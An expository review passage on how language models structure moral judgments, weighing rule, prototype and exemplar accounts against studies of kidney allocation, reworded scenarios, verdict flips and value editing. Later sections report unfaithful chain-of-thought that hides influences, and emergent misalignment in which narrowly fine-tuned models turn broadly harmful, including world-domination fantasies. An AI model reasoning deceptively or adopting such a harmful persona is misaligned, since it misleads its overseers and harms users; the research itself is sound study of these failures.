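*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast. It gave models questions from earlier experiments with people, in which two patients need the same kidney and differ in features such as age, drinking and number of dependants. In the first set of 14 questions, 17 per cent of people's choices went against the majority. The eight models in the comparison went against their own usual choices in between 0.2 and 6 per cent of answers.

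Part of this gap is to be expected, because the human figure combines many people with different values, while each model's figure comes from asking one model repeatedly. Adding a third option, to flip a coin, gave a better test of hesitation. People chose it fairly often, but most models rarely did. Changing the option to "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

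Hosseini suggests in *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), a Penn State account of the study, that people who choose the coin may not want to accept agency over the outcome. Someone could think that one patient has the better claim and still not want to be the one to decide. Choosing the coin can therefore reflect reluctance to decide as well as uncertainty about who should get the kidney.

Another of the experiments shows more about how models combine features. It used eight patient profiles, each young or old, a rare or frequent drinker, and either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. People usually put age before drinking, but they might choose an older patient over a young one who drank often and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the rare drinker over the frequent one, regardless of age or health.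 Dickerson and colleagues compare this with lexicographic ordering, in which a less important feature counts only when the more important ones are tied, as the second letter of a word does in a dictionary when the first letters match.

A weighted sum can give the same choices as this apparent rule. Suppose a patient scores 4 points for being young, 2 for rarely drinking and 1 for being healthy. An old patient who rarely drinks and is healthy scores 3, which is less than the 4 scored by a young patient with neither advantage. Because each feature has only two values, the experiment can't distinguish a strict priority for youth from a heavy weight on it.

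Smaller age differences could distinguish a strict priority for younger patients from a weighted sum. A strict priority would give the kidney to a 30-year-old who drinks heavily over a healthy 31-year-old who rarely drinks. A weighted sum would give the one-year difference little weight and choose the 31-year-old. The same method would work for moral concepts such as dishonesty. If a tiny increase in deception always outweighs a large reduction in harm, the model is applying a priority rule rather than comparing overall resemblance.

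### What firmness shows

Training can make a model's answers firmer without changing how it compares cases, so firm answers don't show that the model uses a rule with a sharp border. Suppose a model with a prototype of dishonesty calls one act dishonest 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, which are odds of 3 to 2 and 2 to 3. If later training raised these odds to the tenth power, the model would call the first act dishonest 98 per cent of the time and the second 2 per cent. The border would be in the same place and the model would still be comparing acts with a prototype, but its answers would look like those of a strict rule.

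Post-training may have an effect of this kind. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that training on people's preferences penalizes noncommittal answers, though they did not test this. Their results include suggestive evidence from three models built on Mistral 7B. Zephyr and OpenHermes were less often near an even split on the plain dilemmas than Mistral's own instruction-tuned version, and they reversed their verdicts more often when the context changed. Because all three share a base model, the difference must come from their later training.

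The kidney researchers directly changed how firmly models choose by fine-tuning four small open models on 3,960 choices by 132 people, including choices to flip a coin. None of the models had chosen the coin before this training. Afterwards they chose it often, but mostly in different cases from people. More than 60 per cent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they did not flip in more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had.

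People's hesitation may be hard to predict. In the version with the coin, the best fine-tuned model predicted 66 per cent of people's answers, about the same as two simple statistical models trained only on these choices. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence about what the language models can represent. It does show that a few thousand examples can change how often a model hesitates, so a lack of hesitation is weak evidence about how the model's concepts are structured. The position of the border, and whether one feature can compensate for another, are better evidence.

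### Stated reasons and the basis of the verdict

When models write out their reasoning before answering, they often quote a rule. The rule may guide the verdict, or the model may already have settled on a verdict, which *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls a pre-committed answer, and then found a rule to justify it. A match between reasons and verdict can't show which happened. When Jin and colleagues asked InstructGPT to explain its verdicts, the explanations always agreed with the verdicts, and in 79 per cent of cases they quoted the literal rule without mentioning the new circumstances.

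Research outside morality gives reason for caution about the reasoning that models write. In earlier work reviewed in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models that relied on a hint in the question mentioned the hint less than 20 per cent of the time. Moral reasoning may hide such influences in a different way. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) examined the reasoning that models wrote under social pressure, such as appeals to authority or majority opinion. On factual questions, models reached the correct conclusion but then gave the answer favoured by the pressure in 35 per cent of the cases classified. On moral questions, the pressure changed the reasoning itself in 82 per cent of cases. A reader would then see an argument that supported the verdict, with no sign that the pressure had changed it.

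Whether a model reasons before or after deciding also affects its decision and the reasons it gives. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. When the groups differed in size, models saved the larger group 79 per cent of the time if they reasoned first and 64 per cent if they decided first. Models that decided first nevertheless appealed more to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved, and less to duties and fairness.

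Across models, how often a model saved the larger group was more closely related to the reasons it gave before deciding than to those it gave afterwards. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier reasoning is a better guide to how models decide, but note that they can't establish causes. A model already inclined to save more people might mention numbers in its reasoning because of that inclination.

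*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared justifications with choices in 13 models, using Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. These run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to applying abstract principles. Another language model assigned the stages and placed 86 per cent of responses at the level of abstract principles, compared with the paper's figure of about 20 per cent for people. Justifications and choices were fairly closely associated overall, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some models, including Llama 4 Scout and GPT-OSS-120B, often cited abstract principles but chose actions that the paper associated with following social rules.

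This mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages describe a person's reasons, and different reasons can support the same act. Someone might keep a promise because society expects it or because of a principle of respect for persons. The high share of abstract principles is more relevant here, because if models use the language of principles in almost every dilemma, that language is little evidence of which verdicts depend on a principle.

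Changing the reasoning is a more direct test. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark for moral reasoning, replaced the reasoning of three open models with arguments that human experts had written for each possible action in 30 cases. The content of these arguments could change the final choice, and the paper calls the models' moral reasoning "moderately faithful". A written argument can therefore guide a verdict, but a model's own reasoning might still follow from a verdict it has already reached.

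The main part of MoReBench scores models' answers against lists of considerations written by philosophers, and even the best models missed many of them. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this scoring underestimates what models know. When they asked three leading models to write such lists, the lists covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' considerations, compared with 68 to 72 per cent for the models' ordinary answers. Across 11 models, considerations found only in the models' lists outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' lists by more than two to one.

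The researchers also had language models rewrite 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria to make them more general. This raised the average score from 71 to 89, though some increase was inevitable because more general criteria are usually easier to meet. The comparison of lists is better evidence that models can identify what matters in a dilemma. That ability doesn't favour any of the three hypotheses, since rules, prototypes and exemplars all depend on morally relevant features. It also makes the reasons a model gives harder to trust, because a model that can list many considerations can support almost any verdict. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results do not settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

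Researchers could test whether a rule quoted in a model's reasoning affects its verdict by replacing the rule with another that fits the same familiar cases. In the earlier worked example, the rule about deception and the rule about harm both fitted all six stored acts but implied different verdicts on the card player's lie. Researchers could insert a plain-language version of either rule into the model's reasoning and ask for a verdict on that lie. If the verdict were the same with both rules, the quoted rule would probably be only a justification. If the verdict changed with the rule, the text would be guiding it, but the model might still use prototypes or exemplars when it had no written rule.

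## New and reworded cases: how robust is each structure?

People will ask models about situations that nobody has tested. For example, a care home might use a synthetic copy of a dead man's voice to persuade his widow, who has dementia, to take her pills. A model's training data probably contains few stories like this. The model could still reach a verdict using a rule, a prototype or a set of exemplars, but each would make it prone to different mistakes.

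### How each structure extends to a new case

The rule in the earlier worked example, "wrong if deception exceeds 0.5, unless harm is below 0.25", permits the voice as long as it does the widow little harm. But that exception was fitted to a surprise party, and none of the six training cases required a clause about impersonating the dead. A rule fails on cases that none of its clauses was designed to handle, but its verdicts on them are just as definite.

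A prototype is most reliable near the centre of a category, where small differences don't change which average is closer. The voice case is far from the typical wrongful lie because the widow benefits, and far from the typical white lie because the deception is so elaborate. When a case is about equally far from both averages, minor details can decide the verdict.

With exemplars, the verdict depends on whether the model has a relevant precedent and on what counts as similar. The closest cases may be parents hiding medicine in jam if the purpose of the deception matters most, or fraudsters cloning a relative's voice to ask for money if the method does.

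The exemplar formula can also give a confident answer when there is no good precedent. Suppose a new case is at distance D from the only permissible case in memory and D + 0.3 from the only wrong one. Then

probability of "permissible" = exp(−cD) / [exp(−cD) + exp(−c(D + 0.3))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−0.3c)]

The distance D to the nearer case cancels out, so with c = 5 the probability is 0.82 whether that case is almost identical to the new one or has very little in common with it. The ratio discards the total similarity, which would have shown that the new case was unfamiliar. Any of the three structures can therefore produce a firm verdict on an unfamiliar case.

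A model with a robust moral concept should give the same verdict when only irrelevant details change, and a different one when something morally important changes. In an example from UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, lying to a spouse is usually acceptable when planning a surprise party, but whether it is Monday or Tuesday makes no difference. Researchers need to test both kinds of change, because a model that condemned every lie would pass the weekday test but fail the surprise-party one.

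### Similar words, different meanings

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. The scenarios came from five published studies and included yelling at a server and stealing a parking space. The researchers suggested that moral judgments may be easy to predict because they depend on features a model can readily detect, such as an intentional agent, damage and a vulnerable victim. These are the parts of Schein and Gray's harm template, and Gray was one of the researchers.

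They also called the result "just one anecdote" and described cases where GPT-3.5 and people disagreed. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not. A model's judgments can correlate highly with people's overall and still differ greatly on individual scenarios, as in the study that Ohio State University described.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether model ratings would still match human ratings when the meaning of a scenario changed. They rewrote 30 of the scenarios, changing the act but keeping most of the words. A group of 374 Americans rated either the originals or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both. The table shows average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, before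 and after the change.

| Original wording → new wording | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Taking a shortcut on a marathon course to win → running on the course to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Closing the elevator before an elderly neighbour can get in → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
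| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners → rightfully convicted ones | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Breaking a wounded combatant's hand to gain information → taking his hand | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |

People's average changed sign for eight of the 30 scenarios, while GPT-4o-mini's never did. The other models were GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and CENTAUR, a version of that Llama model fine-tuned on about ten million human answers from 160 experiments.

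| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | | | 2.20 |

The fall in the correlations makes the problem look a little worse than it is. People rated every original scenario either below −1.9 or at 2.4 and above, and that gap inflates the correlation. Their ratings of the new versions had no such gap, running from −1.87 to 3.01, so even a model that tracked the new meanings fairly well would probably have had a lower correlation. The average change in ratings is better evidence. Llama and CENTAUR changed their ratings about half as much as people did, and GPT-4o-mini changed its ratings less than a fifth as much.

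CENTAUR, which is Llama further trained on millions of human answers, handled these sentences much as Llama did. Learning how people respond in familiar experiments apparently did not teach it which words to attend to in an unfamiliar one.

Schröder and colleagues concluded in 2025 that language models do not simulate human psychology. In October 2026 they revised the paper under a milder title, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as a Reflection of Human Cognition*. The new abstract is more cautious and notes that the drop in similarity varies across models. The 2025 ratings support this, since Llama responded to changes of meaning nearly three times as strongly as GPT-4o-mini.

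### Same conflict, different presentation

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, did the reverse and changed how a story was told while keeping the moral conflict the same. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a dispute and ask who was in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, wrote 11 variations on each post. Two reviewers checked 100 of these and agreed that all of them preserved the conflict.

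The variations were of three kinds. Surface edits removed a sentence, added an irrelevant one, or changed a trivial detail such as the weather. Point-of-view changes retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual language. Persuasion cues added a short remark, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

Four models then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that flipped. Its first column shows the percentage of original posts on which those three runs produced different verdicts.

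| Model | Disagreement between runs | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 |
| All | 8.3 | 7.5 | 24.3 | 10.8 |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the first column as a noise floor and conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond it. That floor is probably too high. Suppose a model gives one verdict on a post 90 per cent of the time and another verdict 10 per cent of the time. Three runs will fail to agree 27 per cent of the time, but a fourth run will differ from the majority only about 12 per cent of the time. The flip rates come from single runs, so chance alone should produce fewer flips than the first column suggests. Surface edits therefore seem to have a small effect of their own,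 most clearly for GPT-4.1.

Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. Third-person versions flipped 27.3 per cent of verdicts and first-person versions 21.3 per cent, usually by spreading blame more widely. One reason may be that a post in the forum's own style resembles thousands of others there, most of which were decided in the narrator's favour, and retelling the story would make it less like them. But a change of narrator can also be a good reason to change the verdict, since narrators may leave out whatever makes them look bad. The researchers also tailored the evaluation prompts to each format, so the changed instructions may account for some of the flips.

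Instructions affected the verdicts in a separate test on 100 of the original posts. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to the system message, which sets up a conversation, changed 22.5 per cent. When the models received only the post and replied freely, 55 per cent of verdicts changed, and the share that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent. This last comparison is less reliable because another model sorted the replies into verdicts, and two people doing the same job agreed only 66 per cent of the time. A free reply might also leave out blame that the model would assign if asked for a verdict.

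Models designed to reason at length were not much steadier. Four of them, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts when a similar test varied the instructions. They tended to re-check their conclusions on posts where their verdicts were unstable, which suggests that ambiguity caused both the re-checking and the instability.

Flips were also more common on ambiguous posts in the main experiment. Verdicts that no one was at fault flipped 54 per cent of the time (the paper elsewhere gives 30 per cent), compared with 9 per cent for verdicts against the other party. All three hypotheses predict this, because a small movement can change the verdict only in a case close to the border between verdicts.

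The narrator of one of these posts had questioned a girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models gave the verdict that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", all three gave the verdict that the narrator was at fault. A rule about what the narrator did to the girlfriend would give the same verdict both times. A prototype or a set of exemplars might not, because readers may often blame people who insist on their innocence in such posts.

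van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not give the variations to people. Readers might also be harsher on a narrator who sounds self-satisfied, so the flip rates show that the models' verdicts depend on presentation but not that they depend on it more than people's do.

### Why wording might have such a large effect

Both results are consistent with a model that relies more on wording than on meaning. Changing "shame" to "shave" altered only one of the sentence's 13 words, and GPT-4o-mini's rating hardly changed. The new sentence, about a shave for a village elder, shares more words with the original, about humiliating him, than with most descriptions of a visit to the barber. Retelling a post in the third person alters much more of the text, and about a quarter of verdicts flipped. Schröder and colleagues argue that we should expect language models to generalize to similar strings of words, but not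 necessarily to similar meanings.

If this explanation is right, we learn more about what a model treats as similar than about whether it uses prototypes or exemplars. Changing one word out of 13 would move a sentence only slightly, whether the model compares it with an average or with each stored case. A rule against humiliating people should have reversed the verdict, but only if the model detected that nobody was being humiliated. The unchanged rating could therefore come from a good rule applied to a misread sentence.

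Counting shared words can't be the whole explanation, however. GPT-4o-mini's rating rose by 2.37 points when the traps were for rats instead of stray cats, a wording change about as small as the one to the beard sentence. When "broke the hand" became "took the hand", its rating changed slightly more than people's did. Sauter and Schirmer found that models also respond to morally relevant additions about consequences and suffering in longer stories. The models evidently respond to some changes of meaning but not others. If the problem is what they treat as similar, retraining their representations might help, as Li and colleagues report for safety.

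The models may also have memorized the original scenarios and people's ratings of them, since the scenarios appeared in papers published between 2015 and 2022. Dillion and colleagues ran checks intended to rule this out. Schröder and colleagues put their 30 original scenarios into a common format beginning "Person X", and every model's ratings still had a correlation of at least 0.97 with people's. This suggests the models didn't need the exact published sentences.

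A memorized scenario could still influence the verdict on a near copy, which would be a literal exemplar effect. The shaving sentence would prompt the model to recall the rating of the shaming one. Researchers could test this by inventing scenarios that have never appeared in print and making the same sort of one-word change. If a model's rating barely changed on those too, recall of a published scenario could not be the reason.

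A model might also have corrected what looked like a mistake. In the new versions, one person cuts off an elder's beard "to shave him" and another "rescued a tree from an injured kitten", and a reader could reasonably suspect an error in either. To prevent this, both people and models were told that surprising words were not errors. People may still have silently corrected some wording. They gave an average of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, which is hard to explain unless some of them read "into" as "across".

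This explanation works poorly for the sentences that make sense as written. A campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners needs no correction, yet GPT-4o-mini rated it almost as highly as a campaign to free innocent ones. A follow-up experiment could ask each model to restate the act before rating it. A model that wrote "shame" would have misread or corrected the sentence, but if it wrote "shave" and still gave −3.8, the problem would be in its moral judgment.

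The age and size of the models probably explain part of the result. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and current models are much better at reading unusual sentences. Some evidence suggests that newer models are also steadier. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added emotional context to everyday situations, and models generally rated acts as more acceptable with positive emotions and less acceptable with negative ones. With negative emotions, Llama 3.1 8B's rating moved by three points or more in over 20 per cent of cases. Ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely moved much.

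But this steadiness doesn't show that newer models would handle the beard sentence correctly. GPT-4o-mini failed on that sentence because its answer stayed extremely steady when "wrongfully" changed to "rightfully". To show that newer models are more robust, researchers would have to run both kinds of test and find that the models' answers change with that word but not with the emotional colouring.

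### Cases that only look forbidden

Reworded sentences are easy to produce, but a model can fail on them just by misreading a word. Cases in which the situation itself is unfamiliar avoid this problem. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzin and colleagues argue that evaluations of moral competence should include such cases. One obstacle they describe, the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Standard dilemmas can't reveal this because models were trained on both the dilemmas and the commentary on them.

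*Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* discusses the example of a man who donates sperm so that his son can have a child, which resembles incest on the surface but has different ethical implications. The child would be the son's genetic half-sibling, which sounds alarming, but no relatives have sex, and the child's genetic parents aren't related as long as the mother is unrelated to the family.

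The three hypotheses make different predictions here. A rule that defines incest as sex between close relatives wouldn't cover the donation. A prototype of incest would probably include close family ties and conception as well as sex, so the donation would partly match it. With exemplars, the answer would depend on whether the closest stored cases were about incest or about women who donate eggs to their sisters.

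Haas and colleagues' example could be adapted to decide between these hypotheses, although the programme of tests they propose does not set out to do so. Researchers could keep the medical procedure the same and make the donor a stranger, a cousin, a brother or the father. They would ask a model whether each donation is incest and, separately, whether it is wrong. A model that applied the rule about sex would answer "no" to the first question every time. A model that relied on resemblance should be more likely to answer "yes" as the donor became a closer relative.

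The second question is necessary because someone can object to the father's donation for reasons other than incest. The son might feel unable to refuse, or the child might find the family confusing. If a model called the donation wrong but not incest, its disapproval could reflect these concerns rather than a faulty concept of incest.

The opposite kind of case, which looks innocent but meets the rule's condition, would also be useful. Suppose two people marry without knowing that they are siblings whom an adoption agency separated at birth. The wedding looks ordinary, but they meet the condition for incest. A model that relied on overall resemblance might miss this, while one that applied the rule would not, though it might still excuse the couple because they didn't know.

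To design such cases, researchers need to know which features a model uses, and agreement with people on familiar cases doesn't show this. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), models broadly reproduced some patterns in people's moral judgments of whistleblowers, but they attributed more helpful and less hostile motives for the disclosure than people did. In four of the five models, ratings of competitive motives were also less closely related to judgments of the whistleblower's character than in people. An employee who exposes a real fraud mainly to ruin a rival would therefore be a good test case, because models might judge that employee more favourably than people do.

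## What happens when a model's values are changed

A developer who changes a model's verdict on one case usually wants its verdicts on similar cases to change too, and its other judgments to stay the same. How far the change spreads depends partly on how the model represents the concept, so the side effects of editing values are evidence about whether the model uses rules, prototypes or exemplars.

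### How far an edit should spread

In the earlier example, a judge learned from six acts scored for deception and harm, and the rule "wrong if deception exceeds 0.5, unless harm is below 0.25" fitted all six. Someone who found this rule too strict could raise the harm threshold to 0.4. The card player's lie, at (0.9, 0.35), and the letting agent's description of a flat as "cosy", at (0.55, 0.26), would then become permissible. A lie at (0.9, 0.41) would still be wrong, although its scores are very close to those of the card player's lie. Acts with deception below 0.5 would keep their verdicts.

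With exemplars, an editor adds or removes cases. The party lie supplied more than nine-tenths of the card player's similarity to permissible acts, so removing it reverses the exemplar model's verdict. With c = 5, the probability of "wrong" changes as follows:

with the party lie: 0.326 / (0.326 + 0.515) = 0.39

without it: 0.326 / (0.326 + 0.043) = 0.88

The same deletion moves the prototype model's average for permissible acts from (0.4, 0.17) to (0.15, 0.15). The card player's lie is now 0.78 from that average instead of 0.53. It is still 0.45 from the average for wrong acts, so the verdict remains "wrong". The table shows the effect of the deletion on four acts.

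| Act | Exemplar probability of "wrong" | Prototype verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Card player's lie | 0.39 → 0.88 | wrong → wrong |
| Surprise-party lie | 0.13 → 0.76 | permissible → wrong |
| "Cosy" flat | 0.24 → 0.34 | permissible → permissible |
| Cruel but mostly true remark | 0.66 → 0.70 | wrong → wrong |

The effect of deleting a case fades with distance from that case in the exemplar model, but in the prototype model the whole border moves. For acts with a deception score of 0.9, the harm needed for a verdict of "wrong" falls from 0.29 to 0.04, and for those with a score of 0.55 it falls from 0.56 to 0.45. The shift is this large only because the category had three members. With 300 permissible acts and the same average, deleting the party lie would move the average by less than 0.002. The exemplar model would still change its verdict on the card player's lie, as long as no other permissible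 act was close to that lie.

Nobody can delete a single case from a trained language model in this way, and its training text probably contained thousands of surprise parties. Developers more often add cases by fine-tuning. Adding the card player's lie to the original six cases, labelled wrong, raises the exemplar model's probability that this lie is wrong to 0.72, and that the party lie is wrong from 0.13 to 0.37. The prototype model now classifies the party lie as wrong too, because the new case moves the average of the wrong cases to (0.9, 0.69). That is 0.49 from the party lie, slightly closer than the average of the permissible cases, at 0.50. The rule doesn't change, because it already classified the card player's lie as wrong.

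These predictions apply to edits that change the concept itself, but an edit may instead change how a model uses the concept. For example, a model could recognize lies as accurately as before but tell more of them.

### Training answers or training representations

Most alignment training rewards good answers and changes the model's internal representations only indirectly. Li and colleagues, who had found weak moral categories in 23 models, compared this approach with training the representations directly. Their method, representational similarity optimization, adjusts a model's activations to match how people categorize moral acts, without telling the model what to answer.

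For example, training on the four acts scored earlier could adjust the weights until the activations for the slashed tyres were far from those for the neighbour's groceries and fairly close to those for the mean remark to a friend. The training would never include a correct answer to any question about the acts.

Both kinds of training used the same moral annotations. Training on answers taught models the judgments but hardly changed their categories, and it made the models more vulnerable to disguised harmful requests. Training on representations improved explicit judgments less, but it consistently made models of different sizes more robust to such requests across several benchmarks.

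The first result fits other evidence that a model's moral judgments can change without a matching change in the categories behind them. *Decoded but Unused* found that the framing of a moral event was already readable in a base model, and that instruction tuning connected it to the model's verdict. Li and colleagues' training on answers may similarly have changed how models used their existing moral categories. That would explain why the models learned the right answers to familiar questions but failed to recognize the same harm in an unfamiliar form.

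Li and colleagues consider their results functional support for the view that prototype-based categories help behaviour adapt to new situations. But the improvement could also come just from separating the categories better, which would help a model with any of the three structures. A rule about harm works better when the model detects harm more clearly, and an exemplar model benefits even more. In the earlier example with 2,000 dimensions, a gap of six standard deviations between care and harm added only 36 to the squared distance, too little to stand out from chance variation. If training widened the gap to 30 standard deviations, it would add 900, and even an exemplar model that weighted every dimension equally would rarely make a mistake.

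A control could test whether prototypes matter. Researchers would keep the same human categories but shuffle the acts within each one, so that some typical cruelties moved to the edge and some marginal ones to the centre. If models trained on the shuffled arrangement became just as robust as those trained on the original, the benefit would come from separating the categories. If they became less robust, the ordering of acts from typical to marginal would matter too. That result alone wouldn't show that the models use prototypes, because a model that uses exemplars might also benefit from a more sensible arrangement.

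The increase in vulnerability after training on answers may have come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the moral annotations. Earlier studies reviewed in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training set is small and harmless. Training on the answers to an equally large set of non-moral questions would test this explanation.

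In March 2026, before the matched comparison, Li and colleagues made a more targeted edit to Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that each stood for one moral idea, then changed the relationships between those features to match vectors based on human annotations. The edited model won 75 per cent of pairwise comparisons on Flames, a benchmark of adversarial prompts that they had not used to build the vectors. A win rate doesn't measure how much better the preferred answers were, so the improvements could have been small. The edit also changed many relationships at once, so it is hard to attribute the gain to typicality, separation or any other property of the new arrangement.

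### Learning values from a few examples

A slightly earlier paper, *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024), tested whether human-like similarity helps machines learn values. The researchers gave simple learning programs a fixed table of similarities between 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. At each step, a program chose one of ten actions and received a score based on people's average moral rating of it, from 0 to 100. Each program trained on 25 of the actions for 1,000 steps, and the researchers then tested it on the other 25 without further feedback.

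The main program predicted an action's rating from its similarity to actions that people had already rated, much as an exemplar model does. The researchers took the similarities from a range of language and embedding models and measured how well they matched people's judgments of which actions were alike. Programs using similarities that matched people's more closely tended to choose new actions with higher average moral ratings, with a correlation of 0.63 across the models. The correlation rose to 0.77 when the researchers counted only the similarities between the 25 new actions and the 25 rated ones. An example therefore helps with a new case mainly if the model's estimate of how alike the two are matches people's.

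In a control condition, programs treated actions as similar when their descriptions were equally long. While learning about morality, these programs chose actions rated below 50 in an average of 594 of the 1,000 steps, compared with 38 for programs that used human similarities. As expected, the human similarities were worse than the length-based ones for predicting the length of a description.

Even for moral ratings, programs with more human-like similarities chose immoral actions slightly more often during the learning phase, although their average scores were higher. Wynn and colleagues also tested nine language models directly, by listing the actions already rated and asking for the next choice. These models rarely chose anything immoral, which left little room for improvement, so the correlation between agreement with human similarity and average score was only 0.1.

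The researchers built similarity into the learning programs, so the experiment did not test whether language models store exemplars. It does show that this kind of learner depends heavily on which cases it treats as similar. A developer who corrects a model's verdict on hiding medicine in jam may want the correction to cover other well-meant deceptions, but a model that groups the case with recipes would apply the correction to the wrong cases.

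### Which feature does an example teach?

Even a well-chosen example has several features, and the model has to infer which one matters. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests this by making a moral value and a superficial preference point to the same choices. For instance, a user might repeatedly choose software that avoids harming people and adapts to its user over software that corrects past errors and always works the same way. The model then has to predict whether the user would choose software that avoids harming people but always works the same way, or software that corrects past errors and adapts to its user.

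Nine models from 2024 and 2025 followed the value in 30 per cent of trials on average, and every model did so less than half the time. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Increasing the number of examples to 40 made almost no difference. Telling models to generalize the underlying value raised the share to 33 per cent, while having them reason in writing lowered it to 25 per cent, apparently because the reasoning often focused on the surface features. The share also varied by value, from well below 30 per cent for keeping faith with people to 51 per cent for tradition.

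The examples supported both explanations equally. If the preferred option is (1, 1) for value and style and the rejected one is (0, 0), the two test options are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each is at a distance of 1 from both earlier options, so prototype and exemplar models with equal weights would choose at random. A rule learner could adopt either a value rule or a style rule. The 30 per cent figure therefore shows that the models gave style more weight than values, whichever structure they used.

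It is also unclear whether people would do better. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told participants which value a user preferred, their predictions matched it 91 per cent of the time, but they did not have to infer it from the mixed examples. The models also did well once the researchers told them which values the options expressed. The models' main difficulty seems to have been working out which value explained the choices.

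The benchmark put its examples in a prompt, and models may generalize differently when they learn from examples in training, as Chan and colleagues found with small transformers. Still, if every honest answer in a training set used to edit a model's values is also apologetic, the model may learn to apologize. Varying the tone of the honest answers and including apologetic lies labelled as wrong would make honesty the only feature that explains all the labels.

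### When a narrow lesson changes a broad disposition

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws, and the models began to behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Some answers included fantasies of world domination. When the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broader misbehaviour disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

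The two training sets contained the same code, so similarity between pieces of code can't explain the difference. The models must have responded to the apparent intention behind the code. The narrow rule "put flaws in code" also fits the first set, but it doesn't explain why the models' conversation changed. An exemplar account could explain the result if the models compared examples by the kind of assistant they suggested, since a malicious programmer resembles other malicious characters. A prototype account could explain it too, if training moved the model's summary of its usual conduct closer to that of a harmful character.

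*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives the second explanation some support. It identifies a small set of directions shared by four unrelated kinds of harmful training data. These directions were present before fine-tuning and seem to represent a persona, or type of character. Removing the activations' component along them throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding that component to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment in up to 45.4 per cent of answers, and stronger additions had larger effects.

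This result helps explain why broad misalignment increased when the researchers spread a fixed amount of bad data over more domains. Examples from medicine, finance and programming have little in common except that they are harmful, so averaging them would strengthen what they share and dilute the rest. An exemplar account can also explain the increase, because with examples from more domains, more new questions would closely match one of them.

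Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment after fine-tuning varied across test questions, and that a model's activations on those questions before fine-tuning could predict its later scores. Training and test prompts whose activations occupied more of the same space also tended to shift in more similar ways. A plain rule about flawed code would not predict this pattern, but the pattern doesn't distinguish between prototypes and exemplars, since similarity to the training data matters in both accounts.

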